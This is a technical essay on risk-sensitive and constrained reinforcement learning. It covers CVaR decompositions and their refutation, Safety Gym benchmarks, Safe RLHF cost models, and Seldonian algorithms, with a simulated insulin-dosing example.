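
VaR is not coherent, but it is also a kind of worst case. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, proves that VaR equals the worst return over a set of outcomes whose total probability is at least 1 − α, when the planner chooses that set as favourably as possible. For the drone, the planner leaves out the crash, and the worst remaining return is 40. With CVaR, the adversary instead chooses which outcomes to emphasise.

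### Robust against which errors?

Maximising CVaR under one model is thus the same as maximising the worst-case mean over a set of models. Chow and colleagues presented this as a reason to use CVaR, since it covers both risk and modelling errors. If the true distribution belongs to the set, the true mean return is guaranteed to be at least as high as the CVaR. But the set depends only on α and the nominal model, and neither indicates how accurate that model is.

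The long and short logs of the cart on the ramp both give a tipping rate of 2%, and hence the same CVaR for a run. At α = 5% the adversary can raise that rate to 40% for both, but the highest plausible rate is 2.3% with the long log and 10.6% with the short one. The adversary's set is therefore far too wide for both logs, and more so for the long one.

A more dangerous failure occurs when the log contains no tips, as sometimes happens with a short log of a dangerous cart. The estimated probability of tipping is then zero, and multiplying it by twenty, or any other factor, still gives zero, so the cart looks perfectly safe at every α. The same problem arises with anything the model leaves out, such as brakes that heat up, because the adversary can only reweight outcomes to which the model assigns nonzero probability.

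The guarantee also covers only the mean. Suppose the drone really crashes on 8% of days and has a normal day on 86%. This distribution belongs to the CVaR set, and its mean of 72.4 is above −152. But the worst 5% of days all end in a crash, so the true CVaR is −200, which is lower than the model predicted. An owner who wants to limit bad days even when the model is wrong has to take the worst CVaR over an uncertainty set, which adds a second adversary.

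### The whole return, or one step at a time

In a problem with several steps, a planner can apply a risk measure to the total return, which researchers call static risk. The alternative is to apply it at each step to the next reward plus the score of everything after it:

ρ( r₁ + ρ( r₂ + ρ( r₃ + … ) ) ).

This is nested, or dynamic, risk, and it can differ greatly from static risk. Suppose each day brings an independent 10% chance of losing 100. Over ten days, the static CVaR at 10% is a loss of 285. The nested CVaR is a loss of 1,000, because the worst 10% of outcomes on each day is a loss of 100. Losing 1,000 would take ten losses in a row, which has a probability of one in ten billion.

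Nested CVaR can be less cautious than static CVaR. Suppose a drone flight has two legs, each with a 10% chance of a crash, and a reward of 100 if the drone survives both and 0 otherwise. The drone crashes on 19% of flights, so the static CVaR at 20% is 5. The nested calculation at the same level gives 50 for the last leg and 25 for the whole flight.

Grand-Clément describes static CVaR as a robust MDP with an unusual uncertainty set. At each step the adversary replaces the nominal transition probability P⁰ with another, P, which can depend on the whole history. The only limit is that, along any history,

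Π P(next state | history)/P⁰(next state | state, action) ≤ 1/α.

At α = 5%, the adversary can multiply the probability of a history by at most 20 in total. If it uses a factor of 4 on the first step, a factor of 5 remains. The probabilities allowed in a state depend on what happened earlier, so errors in different states share one budget. The set of allowed probabilities is therefore not rectangular, and the robust Bellman recursion does not apply. Under nested CVaR, the adversary can use a factor of up to 1/α at every step, regardless of earlier steps, which makes the set rectangular and the recursion valid.

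Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures*, link rectangularity to time consistency. Suppose two plans give the same rewards until tomorrow, and the first scores at least as well as the second in every state that may arise tomorrow. A time-consistent measure then scores the first at least as well as the second today.

Static CVaR breaks this rule, as the small problem in Hau and colleagues' refutation shows. A coin toss sends a robot to site A or site B. At B it earns 10. At A it can wait, which earns 0, or gamble, which earns 100 with a probability of 60% and loses 50 otherwise. With α = 75%, once the robot is at A, the worst 75% of the gamble's results average 20, so gambling beats waiting. At B the two plans are the same. Yet before the coin toss, the plan to gamble has a CVaR of 0 and the plan to wait has a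 CVaR of 3.3, because the results at B are lower than a win at A, and including them leaves most of the wins outside the worst 75%. The robot would therefore plan to wait, but switch to gambling if it reconsidered at A.

The best action can also depend on past rewards, a difficulty that *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025) raises in planning routes for planetary rovers. Suppose the robot always arrives at A, having already earned 200 half the time and nothing the other half. For α = 75%, the best policy gambles if the robot has nothing and waits if it has 200. All results that start from nothing belong to the worst 75%, so only their average matters, and the gamble has the better average. Only the lower half of the results that start from 200 counts, which gives the gamble's possible loss more weight.

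Majumdar and Pavone recommend nested risk for robots because it is time-consistent, but admit that it is harder to interpret. A CVaR of CVaRs over thirty days has no plain meaning comparable to "the average of the worst 5% of months", which an owner can understand.

### An algorithm that tracks the remaining budget

Chow and colleagues wanted to keep the static measure and still plan step by step. Their idea was to make the adversary's remaining budget part of the state. Let y be a risk level that starts at α. The recursion for the value of state s at level y is

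V(s, y) = max over a of [ min over ξ of Σ p(s′) ξ(s′) ( r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′, y ξ(s′)) ) ].

The adversary multiplies the probability p(s′) of each next state by a factor ξ(s′). No factor can exceed 1/y, and the new probabilities must add up to 1. If the adversary doubles a state's probability, y doubles in that state and the largest factor allowed from there halves. If the adversary makes a state less likely, y falls there, which allows larger factors if the robot reaches that state. At y = 1 the adversary can no longer change the probabilities, and the planner maximises the ordinary expected return.

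This looked like a large practical gain. The older approach adds the running total of rewards to the state, and that total may be unbounded. The risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so a program can cover it with a fine grid and interpolate. A single table of values would also give the best policy for every starting α.

Other groups developed faster algorithms based on the method and extended it to models with unknown parameters, and one group used it to plan the motion of automated vehicles.

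### The wrong exchange

The decomposition behind the algorithm is correct if the policy is fixed in advance. Pflug and Pichler had published it for that case, and Hau and colleagues give a new proof. The error arises when the program also chooses the policy.

The actual problem is a maximum over policies of a minimum over the adversary's choices, so the planner commits to a policy before the adversary responds. In the recursion, the adversary first divides its budget among the next states, and the planner then picks an action in each of them, already knowing y. The 2015 proof relies on the assumption that this change of order makes no difference.

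The order of moves often matters, because whoever moves second knows more. In an example from Bäuerle and Glauner, a controller picks a number between 0 and 1, nature picks the bias of a coin with sides labeled 0 and 1, and the controller earns the squared distance between the number and the result of the flip. If nature picks the bias after seeing the number, the controller's best choice is 1/2, which earns 1/4. If the controller picks the number after seeing the bias, nature's best choice is a fair coin, and the controller earns 1/2 on average by picking either 0 or 1.

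The same thing happens in the problem with the coin toss at α = 50%. The adversary can double any probability, so it can send the robot to A with any probability from 0 to 1. If it chooses the probability ζ, the risk level at A becomes ζ, and it can use the rest of its budget to make the gamble worse. The scores for three values of ζ are as follows.

| Adversary's probability of A | Plan to gamble | Plan to wait | Better of the two |
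|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

In the top row, the risk level at A is 0.4 and a loss has a nominal probability of 40%, so the adversary can make the loss certain. The score is 0.4 × (−50) + 0.6 × 10 = −14, and no other ζ is worse for the gambler. Against a robot that waits, the adversary does best by always sending it to A, for a score of 0. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0. A direct calculation gives the same value for waiting, since the robot earns 0 or 10 with equal probability and the worse half of its outcomes is 0.

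The recursion instead takes the better action for each ζ and then lets the adversary minimise over the last column. The minimum over all ζ, not just these three, is 4. No policy achieves this value, because the robot would have to gamble when the adversary makes A very likely and wait otherwise, and a robot at A cannot observe the choices of an imaginary adversary. A finer grid of risk levels would not help, because 4 is the exact solution of the recursion.

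Hau and colleagues concluded that two theorems in the 2015 paper are false and that the same flaw undermines the optimality of methods in five later papers. Chapman and colleagues, one of the groups behind those later papers, had already hinted at the problem. A policy from the algorithm may still be good, but there is no longer any assurance that it is the best one or that its computed value is its CVaR.

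### What the risk level leaves out

Godbout and Durand (2025) proved in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that the computed value is never below the true CVaR of the policy that the algorithm returns. Any error is therefore optimistic, which is the dangerous direction for a certificate. In the example, someone who required a CVaR of at least 3 would approve a robot that cannot do better than 0.

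Their explanation starts from the adversary's best attack on the policy as the robot carries it out. The recursion can represent this attack only if every point in every history can be given a risk level so that three conditions hold at once. The levels must multiply out to the attack's total reweighting, they must average correctly at each step, and the policy's table must list, at each assigned level, the action the robot takes. The last condition always holds for a policy that ignores the risk level, which is why evaluating a fixed policy works.

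Godbout and Durand applied this to a version of the problem with a bold, a moderate and a cautious action at A. At α = 50%, the algorithm's adversary leaves the coin fair, so the risk level at A is 0.5 and the robot takes the cautious action. A robot that is always cautious at A does worst when it is sent there every time, which requires a risk level of 1. But at that level the policy's table lists the bold action. The recursion therefore never tests the cautious action against its worst case, and it misses the best action, the moderate one.

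In this problem, a single table also cannot give the best action for every α. For starting levels of 25%, 50% and 75%, the best actions at A are cautious, moderate and bold respectively. But the robot's risk level at A is 0.5 under all three best policies, so no rule based only on the state and the risk level can choose the right action in each case, whatever algorithm produces it. Godbout and Durand advise training a separate policy for each level of risk that matters.

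### Methods that remain correct

The older approach survives. It relies on another formula for CVaR:

CVaR = max over z of [ z − E[ max(z − X, 0) ]/α ].

For a fixed target z, the bracket is z minus a penalty for the average shortfall below z. The planner adds the running total of rewards to the state, solves an ordinary MDP with this penalty at the end, and repeats for other values of z. The order of optimisation does not matter, because the planner maximises over both z and the policy. In the coin-toss problem at α = 50%, gambling scores at most −14, at z = 10, while waiting scores up to 0. Hau and colleagues list Bäuerle and Ott's 2011 method among those their result does not affect. The running total also gives the robot the information it needed when it arrived at A with either 200 points or nothing. The drawbacks are a larger state space and a new search for each α.

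Hau and colleagues prove that a recursion over risk levels does work for VaR. A policy has a VaR of at least z if its total chance of falling short of z is at most α, and the planner decides how to divide this allowance among the next states. The planner also chooses the actions, so both steps are maximisations and their order can be swapped. But VaR does not measure how bad the outcomes in the tail are. At α = 20%, maximising VaR means gambling at A, because a loss there has an overall probability of exactly 20%, which is within the allowance. The choice would be the same if the loss were 50,000 instead of 50.

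Entropic risk is the most convenient of these measures for planning. The divergence over a whole history is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, so the adversary's bill also splits into steps. Without discounting, the recursion is

V(s) = max over a of −(1/λ) log E[ exp( −λ( r(s, a, s′) + V(s′) ) ) ],

with no additional state and no difference between static and nested risk. It can also be used for EVaR, which is the maximum over λ of the entropic risk minus log(1/α)/λ. The planner solves the recursion for a range of λ and keeps the best result. A more direct recursion for EVaR over risk levels, which Ni and Lai proposed in 2022, is wrong even for a fixed policy, as Hau and colleagues showed. The drawback of entropic risk is that λ has no everyday meaning, so an owner who can say which fraction of bad days matters still has to translate that into a value of λ.

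An engineer can also check any fixed policy without recursion, by simulating 10,000 runs and averaging the worst 500 returns to estimate its CVaR at 5%. This would have exposed the gap between 4 and 0 in the coin-toss problem, but it can't detect an error in the simulator, which uses the same probabilities as the planner.

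## Limits on average harm: Safety Gym and Safe RLHF

A risk measure gives good and bad outcomes a single score, so a large enough reward can offset a crash. A designer who objects to this trade can count harm separately and limit it. In a constrained MDP, every step produces a cost c as well as a reward r. If J(π) is the expected return of policy π and C(π) is its expected total cost, the problem is

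max over π of J(π), subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the limit. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, call this the most widely adopted approach in safe reinforcement learning, the field that studies how to train policies by trial and error without causing too much harm.

For the cart on the ramp with a 2% tipping rate, suppose a tip costs 1 and costs are discounted like rewards. Always going fast then has a return of 25.4 and an expected cost of 0.17, while always going slowly has a return of 20 and no cost. If the owner sets the cost limit at 0.1, always going fast exceeds it and always going slowly uses none of it. The best policy goes fast at random 55% of the time, for a cost of exactly 0.1 and a return of 23.2. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) associate such randomisation with problems that have several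 constraints, but the cart needs it with only one.

### Putting a price on harm

Lagrangian methods turn the limit into a price. For a multiplier λ ≥ 0, let

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ( C(π) − d ).

If λ is fixed, maximising L means solving an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, because the remaining term λd is the same for every policy. The maximum, g(λ), is an upper bound on the best return within the limit, because a policy that meets the limit has C(π) − d ≤ 0, so its L is at least as large as its return. Minimising g over λ gives the tightest bound. In a finite MDP, return and cost are both linear in the discounted frequencies with which a policy takes each action in each state. The constrained problem is therefore a linear program, so the tightest bound equals the best return within the limit.

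For the cart, the right penalty is 32 points per tip. Going fast is then worth 25.4 − 32 × 0.17 = 20, the same as going slowly, and g(32) = 20 + 32 × 0.1 = 23.2, which matches the return of the best policy.

A learning algorithm doesn't know this price and has to find it by feedback. It alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating

λ ← max( 0, λ + η( C(π) − d ) ),

where η is a step size. Suppose λ starts at 0 and η is 100. The cart goes fast and exceeds the limit by 0.07, so each update raises λ by about 7. After five updates λ is about 35, and the cart switches to slow runs. Its cost is now 0.1 below the limit, so λ falls by 10 and the fast runs resume. From then on λ swings around 32. The average cost over these rounds approaches 0.1, but every individual policy either breaks the limit or leaves it unused. Neural networks change more gradually, which dampens the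 swings without necessarily removing them.

### Constrained policy optimisation

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) wanted every policy during training to stay within the limit, not just the last one. At each update, their algorithm, CPO, considers only policies close to the current one, meaning that their average Kullback–Leibler divergence from it is at most δ. Among those whose estimated cost is within the limit, it picks the one with the highest estimated return. The estimates use states that the current policy visited, so CPO can evaluate a new policy without running it on the robot.

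These estimates are slightly wrong because a new policy visits different states. Achiam and colleagues proved that the error is limited:

C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε/(1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action before the old policy takes over. The guarantee is weak when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is 1,400ε. A robot that incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever has a discounted cost of 100, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.07.

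This bound applies only if the update is solved exactly. For a neural network with thousands of parameters, CPO uses linear approximations of the return and cost and a quadratic approximation of the divergence, all estimated from sampled runs. The resulting policy can exceed the cost limit by more than the bound. If no permitted step then appears to meet the limit, CPO takes a recovery step that reduces cost without considering its effect on reward.

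In the 2017 experiments, simulated robots earned rewards for running in a wide circle that extended beyond a safe area, or for collecting apples among bombs. Achiam and colleagues found that CPO kept costs near the limit, whereas a Lagrangian method often overshot or overcorrected. In most of these experiments, they added a safety margin by including the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state in the cost. When they tried fixed penalties, a four-legged robot incurred very high costs with a penalty of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a penalty of 5.

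### Safety Gym

In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for safe reinforcement learning, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A rolling point, a wheeled car or a four-legged robot has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target. Depending on the task, it must avoid danger zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The three robots, three tasks and two levels of danger make 18 environments, and the layout changes at random in every episode.

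An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the episode's cost. The limit was an average cost of 25 per episode, so a robot could spend an average of 2.5% of its time in unsafe contact and still pass. Ray and colleagues tested PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms that ignore costs, along with a Lagrangian version of each, and CPO. The table gives averages over all 18 environments as percentages of PPO's result.

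| Algorithm | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 109% | 113% | 100% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |

The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit but gave up most of the return. CPO kept much more of the return but exceeded the limit in almost every environment. Ray and colleagues attributed the violations to approximation errors and inferred that the new environments were harder than those of 2017. They had also left out the learned predictor of unsafe states that provided a safety margin in the earlier experiments, so the two sets of results are not fully comparable.

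The four-legged robot had the worst results. It learned to walk and do its tasks with PPO, but PPO-Lagrangian achieved only 0% of PPO's return and TRPO-Lagrangian 5%. CPO exceeded the cost limit by slightly more than PPO, which has no cost constraint. A robot that barely moves can easily avoid hazards, so a low cost means little unless the return is also respectable.

### Later benchmarks

Researchers now mostly use *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a maintained successor to Safety Gym. The limit of 25 is still a default, although *SGPC* (2026) also tests limits of 15 and 5.

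Tomilin and colleagues built their benchmark to run on graphics processors, which makes simulation 25 to 180 times as fast at peak. They trained seven safe methods and plain PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, again with a limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in 96% of the 24 cases, but it had the highest return among the methods that met the limit in only two cases. P3O, which raises its penalty while the robot violates the limit, had the highest return among those methods in eight cases but met the limit in only 71%.

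Some of these differences reflect tuning. Reducing one general PPO setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward on a pushing task from about 30 to about 81, enough to overtake a method that had looked better. Robots that had to learn from camera images did much worse. Tomilin and colleagues found that on five of the eight tasks, no method, including plain PPO, learned anything useful from them.

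### What an average hides

A low average cost can come from many small violations or a few severe ones. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) reports both the average cost and the share of episodes without any violation. On one navigation task, TRPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 17, below the usual limit of 25. But 79% of episodes had no violation, so the other 21% must have averaged about 80 unsafe steps each. When a hopping robot had to obey a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of only 2.9, yet 42% of episodes contained a violation, twice the share in the navigation task.

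Wagner and colleagues accept average limits for wear or battery use, where small amounts add up and no single one is a disaster, but they argue that no positive limit is acceptable for collisions with people. One reply is to redefine the cost so that a run has a cost of 1 if it contains a collision and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the probability of a collision, and the owner can set the limit as low as necessary. But with a limit of one in a million, a learning algorithm would have almost nothing to learn from because it would hardly ever encounter a violation.

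When the limit is zero, the cost can never be below it, so λ can rise but never fall, and a few bad early rounds can leave a robot permanently overcautious. CPO has a different problem with a limit of zero. Suppose a corridor leads to a room with a prize and a hazard. A robot that has hit the hazard can reduce its cost fastest by avoiding the corridor, so CPO's recovery step teaches it to stay out, even though it could have learned to enter and take the prize safely.

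Wagner and colleagues therefore require each update to achieve only 75% of the largest cost reduction available, which leaves room to improve the return. They proved that in a finite MDP, an exact version of this method converges to the lowest possible cost and the best return at that cost. On the navigation task, the method had no violations in 68% of episodes, compared with 86% for CPO, but its average reward was 2.4, compared with −1.5 for CPO. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and Wagner and colleagues recommend additional safeguards when the policy is in use.

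The limit also permits a lot of harm during training. A robot in Safety Gym that met the limit exactly throughout 10 million training steps would make 250,000 unsafe contacts. Ray and colleagues point out that under standard methods that don't store past experience, a robot has to keep having accidents to learn from them. These contacts harm nobody in simulation, but the measured rate of unsafe contact then applies only to the simulator.

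### Safe RLHF

Researchers have since applied the same definition to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to a prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action.

A single reward model has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. If a user asks how to commit a crime, detailed instructions are more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to rank each pair of responses separately on the two criteria. The workers also marked each response as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and as unsafe otherwise.

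The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R and the harmfulness rankings a cost model C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people consider response y more harmful than response z is

1/(1 + exp( −(C(y) − C(z)) )).

Rankings determine only the differences between scores, so a score learned from rankings alone doesn't show whether a response is harmful. Dai and colleagues solved this by adding an imaginary response with a score of zero. They trained the model as if every unsafe response ranked as more harmful than this one and every safe response as less harmful. Harmful responses therefore tend to get positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

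The original goal was a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. Dai and colleagues considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, and replaced it with

E[ C(response) ] + d ≤ 0,

where a larger d is stricter. The training loop alternates between updating the language model, with reward R − λC, and updating λ, which rises while the average cost is too high. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes an early version, identifies the algorithm as PPO-Lagrangian, the method from Safety Gym.

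Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a small language model that gave both harmful and harmless answers, in three rounds. In each round they collected new responses and rankings and retrained both scoring models before fine-tuning the language model again. By the second round the model handled most of the original safety prompts well, so researchers attacked it by hand to find new weaknesses and added the successful prompts to the set.

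According to human evaluators, the final model was significantly more helpful and less harmful than the original. It also balanced the two goals better than models trained with a fixed weight on cost. *BeaverTails* reports that fine-tuning shifted the distribution of costs downwards on adversarial prompts, but a cost model assigned those costs. The training aims to lower such scores, so the human judgments are stronger evidence.

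A limit on average cost is weaker in Safe RLHF than in Safety Gym. Costs in Safety Gym are never negative, so an average of 25 implies that at most one episode in ten can have a cost of 250 or more. In Safe RLHF, harmless responses have negative costs, which can offset the positive costs of harmful ones. If half of the responses score −4 and the other half +3, the average is −0.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though half of its responses are harmful.

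### Limits with a confidence level, and limits on the tail

Later work keeps the two scoring models. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also process images, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty in place of the adjustable multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates a response.

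Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address the risk that a model's average cost appears to meet the limit only by luck. They set some prompts aside before training. During training, they require the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay below the limit, which leaves some margin. They then compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost for the reserved prompts. If the bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

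For example, suppose the limit is zero and the costs of 1,000 test responses have a standard deviation of 2. The 95% upper bound is about 0.1 above the sample average, so a model with an average of −0.15 passes and one with −0.1 narrowly fails. Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They reported that it produced safe models with high probability, with some improvements in both helpfulness and harmlessness over earlier methods.

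This guarantee accounts for sampling error in the average, but harmless responses can still offset harmful ones. The bound also assumes that the sample average is approximately normal, which fails if very high costs are very rare. If one response in 10,000 had a cost of 5,000, these responses would add 0.5 to the true average, but a sample of 1,000 test responses would include none of them 90% of the time.

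Other methods constrain the tail of the cost distribution directly. Zhang and Weng (2021), in *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to predict the whole distribution of total cost, so the designer can limit its CVaR, its variance or the probability of reaching a bad state. In the navigation example with an average cost of 17, the worst 21% of episodes average about 80, so the policy would exceed a CVaR limit of 25 at that level. For language models, a 2026 method called RAD replaces the limit on average cost with a dominance constraint, which is a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

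### When the model or the cost is wrong

All these limits apply to the environment or prompts used in training. A robust constrained MDP requires the cost to stay within the limit under every model in an uncertainty set U:

max over π of [ min over P in U of J(π, P) ], subject to C(π, P) ≤ d for every P in U.

With an estimated tipping rate of 2%, the cart's best policy goes fast on 55% of runs. But with the short log, the rate could be as high as 10.6%, and the policy would then have an expected cost of 0.38, almost four times the limit. The robust policy goes fast on only 10% of runs. If the true rate is 2%, its return is 20.7, compared with 23.2 for the first policy. With the long log, the rate could be only as high as 2.3%, so the robust policy goes fast on 48% of runs and has a return of 22.8.

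Subtracting λc from the reward is less reliable in the robust problem. With a single model, it gives an ordinary MDP. With an uncertainty set, one model may give the lowest return and another the highest cost, as happened with patients and beds in the intensive-care study. A robust MDP with reward r − λc uses the single model that is worst for the combination, so it can underestimate the damage in such cases. The argument that the Lagrangian bound is exact also fails in general, because worst-case returns and costs are no longer linear in the frequencies of states and actions.

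For language models, the main uncertainty is which prompts users will send. If a model's average cost is −2 on ordinary prompts and +3 on adversarial ones, it passes when 10% of prompts are adversarial and fails when half are. A robust version would set a separate limit for each kind of prompt, but this works only for the kinds the designer has thought of.

An uncertainty set over environments or prompts doesn't help if the cost function is wrong. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that a designer who cannot write a correct reward function may not be able to write a correct cost function either. Ray and colleagues reply that people can teach a system costs with the same methods they use to teach it rewards, and conjecture that learned costs will transfer better between tasks. For example, a rule against hitting people applies to a robot whatever it is building.

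*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) tests learned costs on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, where the true cost is known. The cost limit was 20. PPO-Lagrangian, trained on the true cost function, had true costs between 18.5 and 20.8. PPO-BT, a learned-cost baseline named after the Bradley–Terry model, exceeded the limit on all six tasks, with a true cost of 28.2 on the worst. RLSF, another method with learned costs, stayed within the limit on every task but got only a quarter of PPO-Lagrangian's reward on the goal task. The paper's proposed method did better, with true costs between 17.8 and 20.7.

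Bradley–Terry scores also measure agreement about a ranking, not the severity of harm. If one response scores 3 points above another, about 95% of people would be expected to call it more harmful, whether the difference is a rude word or instructions for making a poison. The average score can therefore look acceptable even when a few responses are very dangerous. Training makes this worse because it favours responses whose harm the cost model underestimates. Dai and colleagues' repeated rounds of attack and relabelling can correct such errors, but only if the attackers find the responses and the crowdworkers recognise them as harmful.

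## Bounding the probability of a harmful policy from data: insulin dosing

An algorithm that learns from a fixed set of records can only estimate how much harm a new policy would cause. If it compares enough policies, it will probably find one that looks harmless in the records by luck. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a way to limit the probability of this mistake. They tested it on simulated insulin dosing for people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma and death.

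### A limit on the algorithm's mistakes

The user supplies a function g that measures undesirable behaviour, with g(π) > 0 if policy π is unacceptable, and a tolerated probability δ. The designer then has to build an algorithm a that satisfies

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the data and a(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns. Thomas and colleagues call such an algorithm Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels.

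Only the data are random in this formula. If 1,000 clinics each collect their own records and run the algorithm with δ = 5%, on average at most 50 of them will get an unacceptable policy. A chance constraint instead limits the probability that a given policy causes harm in use. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the work, points out that a policy either meets a chance constraint or doesn't, and the user may never find out which. The two limits can be combined by defining g as the probability of a hypoglycaemic episode minus 1%. A Seldonian algorithm with δ = 5% then has at most a 5% chance of returning a policy whose risk of an episode is above 1%.

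The user has to recognise a bad outcome in a record, but doesn't need to know which policies lead to it. If the data are too scarce to support any new policy, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the current policy stays in place. This output counts as safe by definition, so an algorithm that always returned it would be Seldonian but useless. An algorithm's usefulness in practice depends on how much data it needs before it returns a policy.

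### Testing a policy that nobody has used

The usual Seldonian algorithm splits the data in two. It uses the first part to find a candidate policy that is predicted to perform well and pass a safety test. It then uses the second part to test that candidate once, and returns it only if an upper confidence bound on g is zero or less. It splits the data because every extra test on the same data adds another chance of a false pass, as with the ten dangerous ramps. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) used a fifth of the data for the search and the rest for the test.

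The test data come from the old policy, so the algorithm has to work out how the candidate would have performed. Estimating a policy's performance from another policy's records is known as off-policy evaluation, and a common method is importance sampling. Let π₀ be the old policy, π the candidate, and R(τ) the return of a recorded history τ. The weighted return of that history is

R(τ) × Π π(aₜ | sₜ)/π₀(aₜ | sₜ),

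with one factor for each decision. A history that the candidate would produce three times as often as the old policy counts three times as much.

The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's expected return. The probability of a history is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio and nobody has to estimate them. Importance sampling therefore needs only the old policy's action probabilities, whereas worst-case planning needs an uncertainty set around the transition probabilities. But the old policy must have some chance of taking every action that the candidate might take.

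Hoeffding's inequality turns the average into a bound. If n independent values lie in a range of width b, then with probability at least 1 − δ their true mean is no lower than the sample mean minus

b √( ln(1/δ)/(2n) ).

For 1,000 returns between 0 and 1 and δ = 5%, this margin is about 0.039. A candidate with an average return of 0.70 therefore has a lower bound of 0.661 and would pass a test that requires at least 0.65.

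But weighted returns can be much larger than 1. Suppose a treatment involves ten choices between two doses. The old policy picks each dose half the time, and the candidate picks the higher one 90% of the time. Each choice multiplies the weight by 1.8 for the higher dose or 0.2 for the lower, so the weight of a history can reach 1.8¹⁰, or 357. The margin grows to 13.8, which is useless for a return between 0 and 1, and bringing it back to 0.039 would take 127 million histories. Hoeffding's inequality is crude because it uses only the range, but the weights also vary a lot in practice. By a standard rule of thumb, 1,000 histories from the old policy are about as informative as seven from the candidate.

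Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh compared three tighter bounds. One caps large weighted returns before averaging them. If returns are never negative, capping cannot raise the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true average. The other two use Student's t-test, which assumes that the average is approximately normal, and the bootstrap, which recomputes the average on 2,000 random resamples of the data. On skewed data similar to weighted returns, the capped bound made no errors in 100,000 trials, while the bootstrap made errors in about 5% of them, as intended. On a standard problem in which a weak car must build momentum to climb a hill, the capped bound needed 400 to 900 runs to improve the policy, while the bootstrap needed as few as 50.

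Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if its bound relies on an approximation such as normality. Such algorithms are common because, as *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes, strict intervals are usually too pessimistic to use. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) reports that a tight version of the capped bound can require 10 million runs. It gets much tighter bounds from 30 runs by assuming that similar states have similar values, but those bounds may not hold if the assumption is wrong.

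### Insulin doses for a simulated patient

The insulin experiment used a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. A simulated adult eats three meals a day, with random sizes and times. Before each meal the patient injects

dose = (blood glucose − 108)/CF + carbohydrates/CR.

The policy consists of two numbers, CF and CR, which have to suit the individual. For a glucose level of 168 mg/dL and a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, CF = 12 and CR = 10 give a dose of 5 + 6 = 11 units. Lowering CR to 8.5 raises the dose to 12.1 units. In this patient, CR = 8.5 and CF = 10 caused frequent hypoglycaemia.

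The study assumes that a physician has narrowed CR to between 8.5 and 11 and CF to between 10 and 15, and that the patient uses a random pair from this range each day. The algorithm can replace the range with any of 27 smaller ones, each covering a quarter of it. Because a pair of settings lasts all day, importance sampling needs only one weight per history. To evaluate a smaller range, the algorithm averages the results from the days whose settings fell inside it, which would be about 19 days out of 75.

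With only 27 candidates, the team did not need to split the data. It ran a t-test on each candidate and divided the 5% error allowance among 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the current policy.

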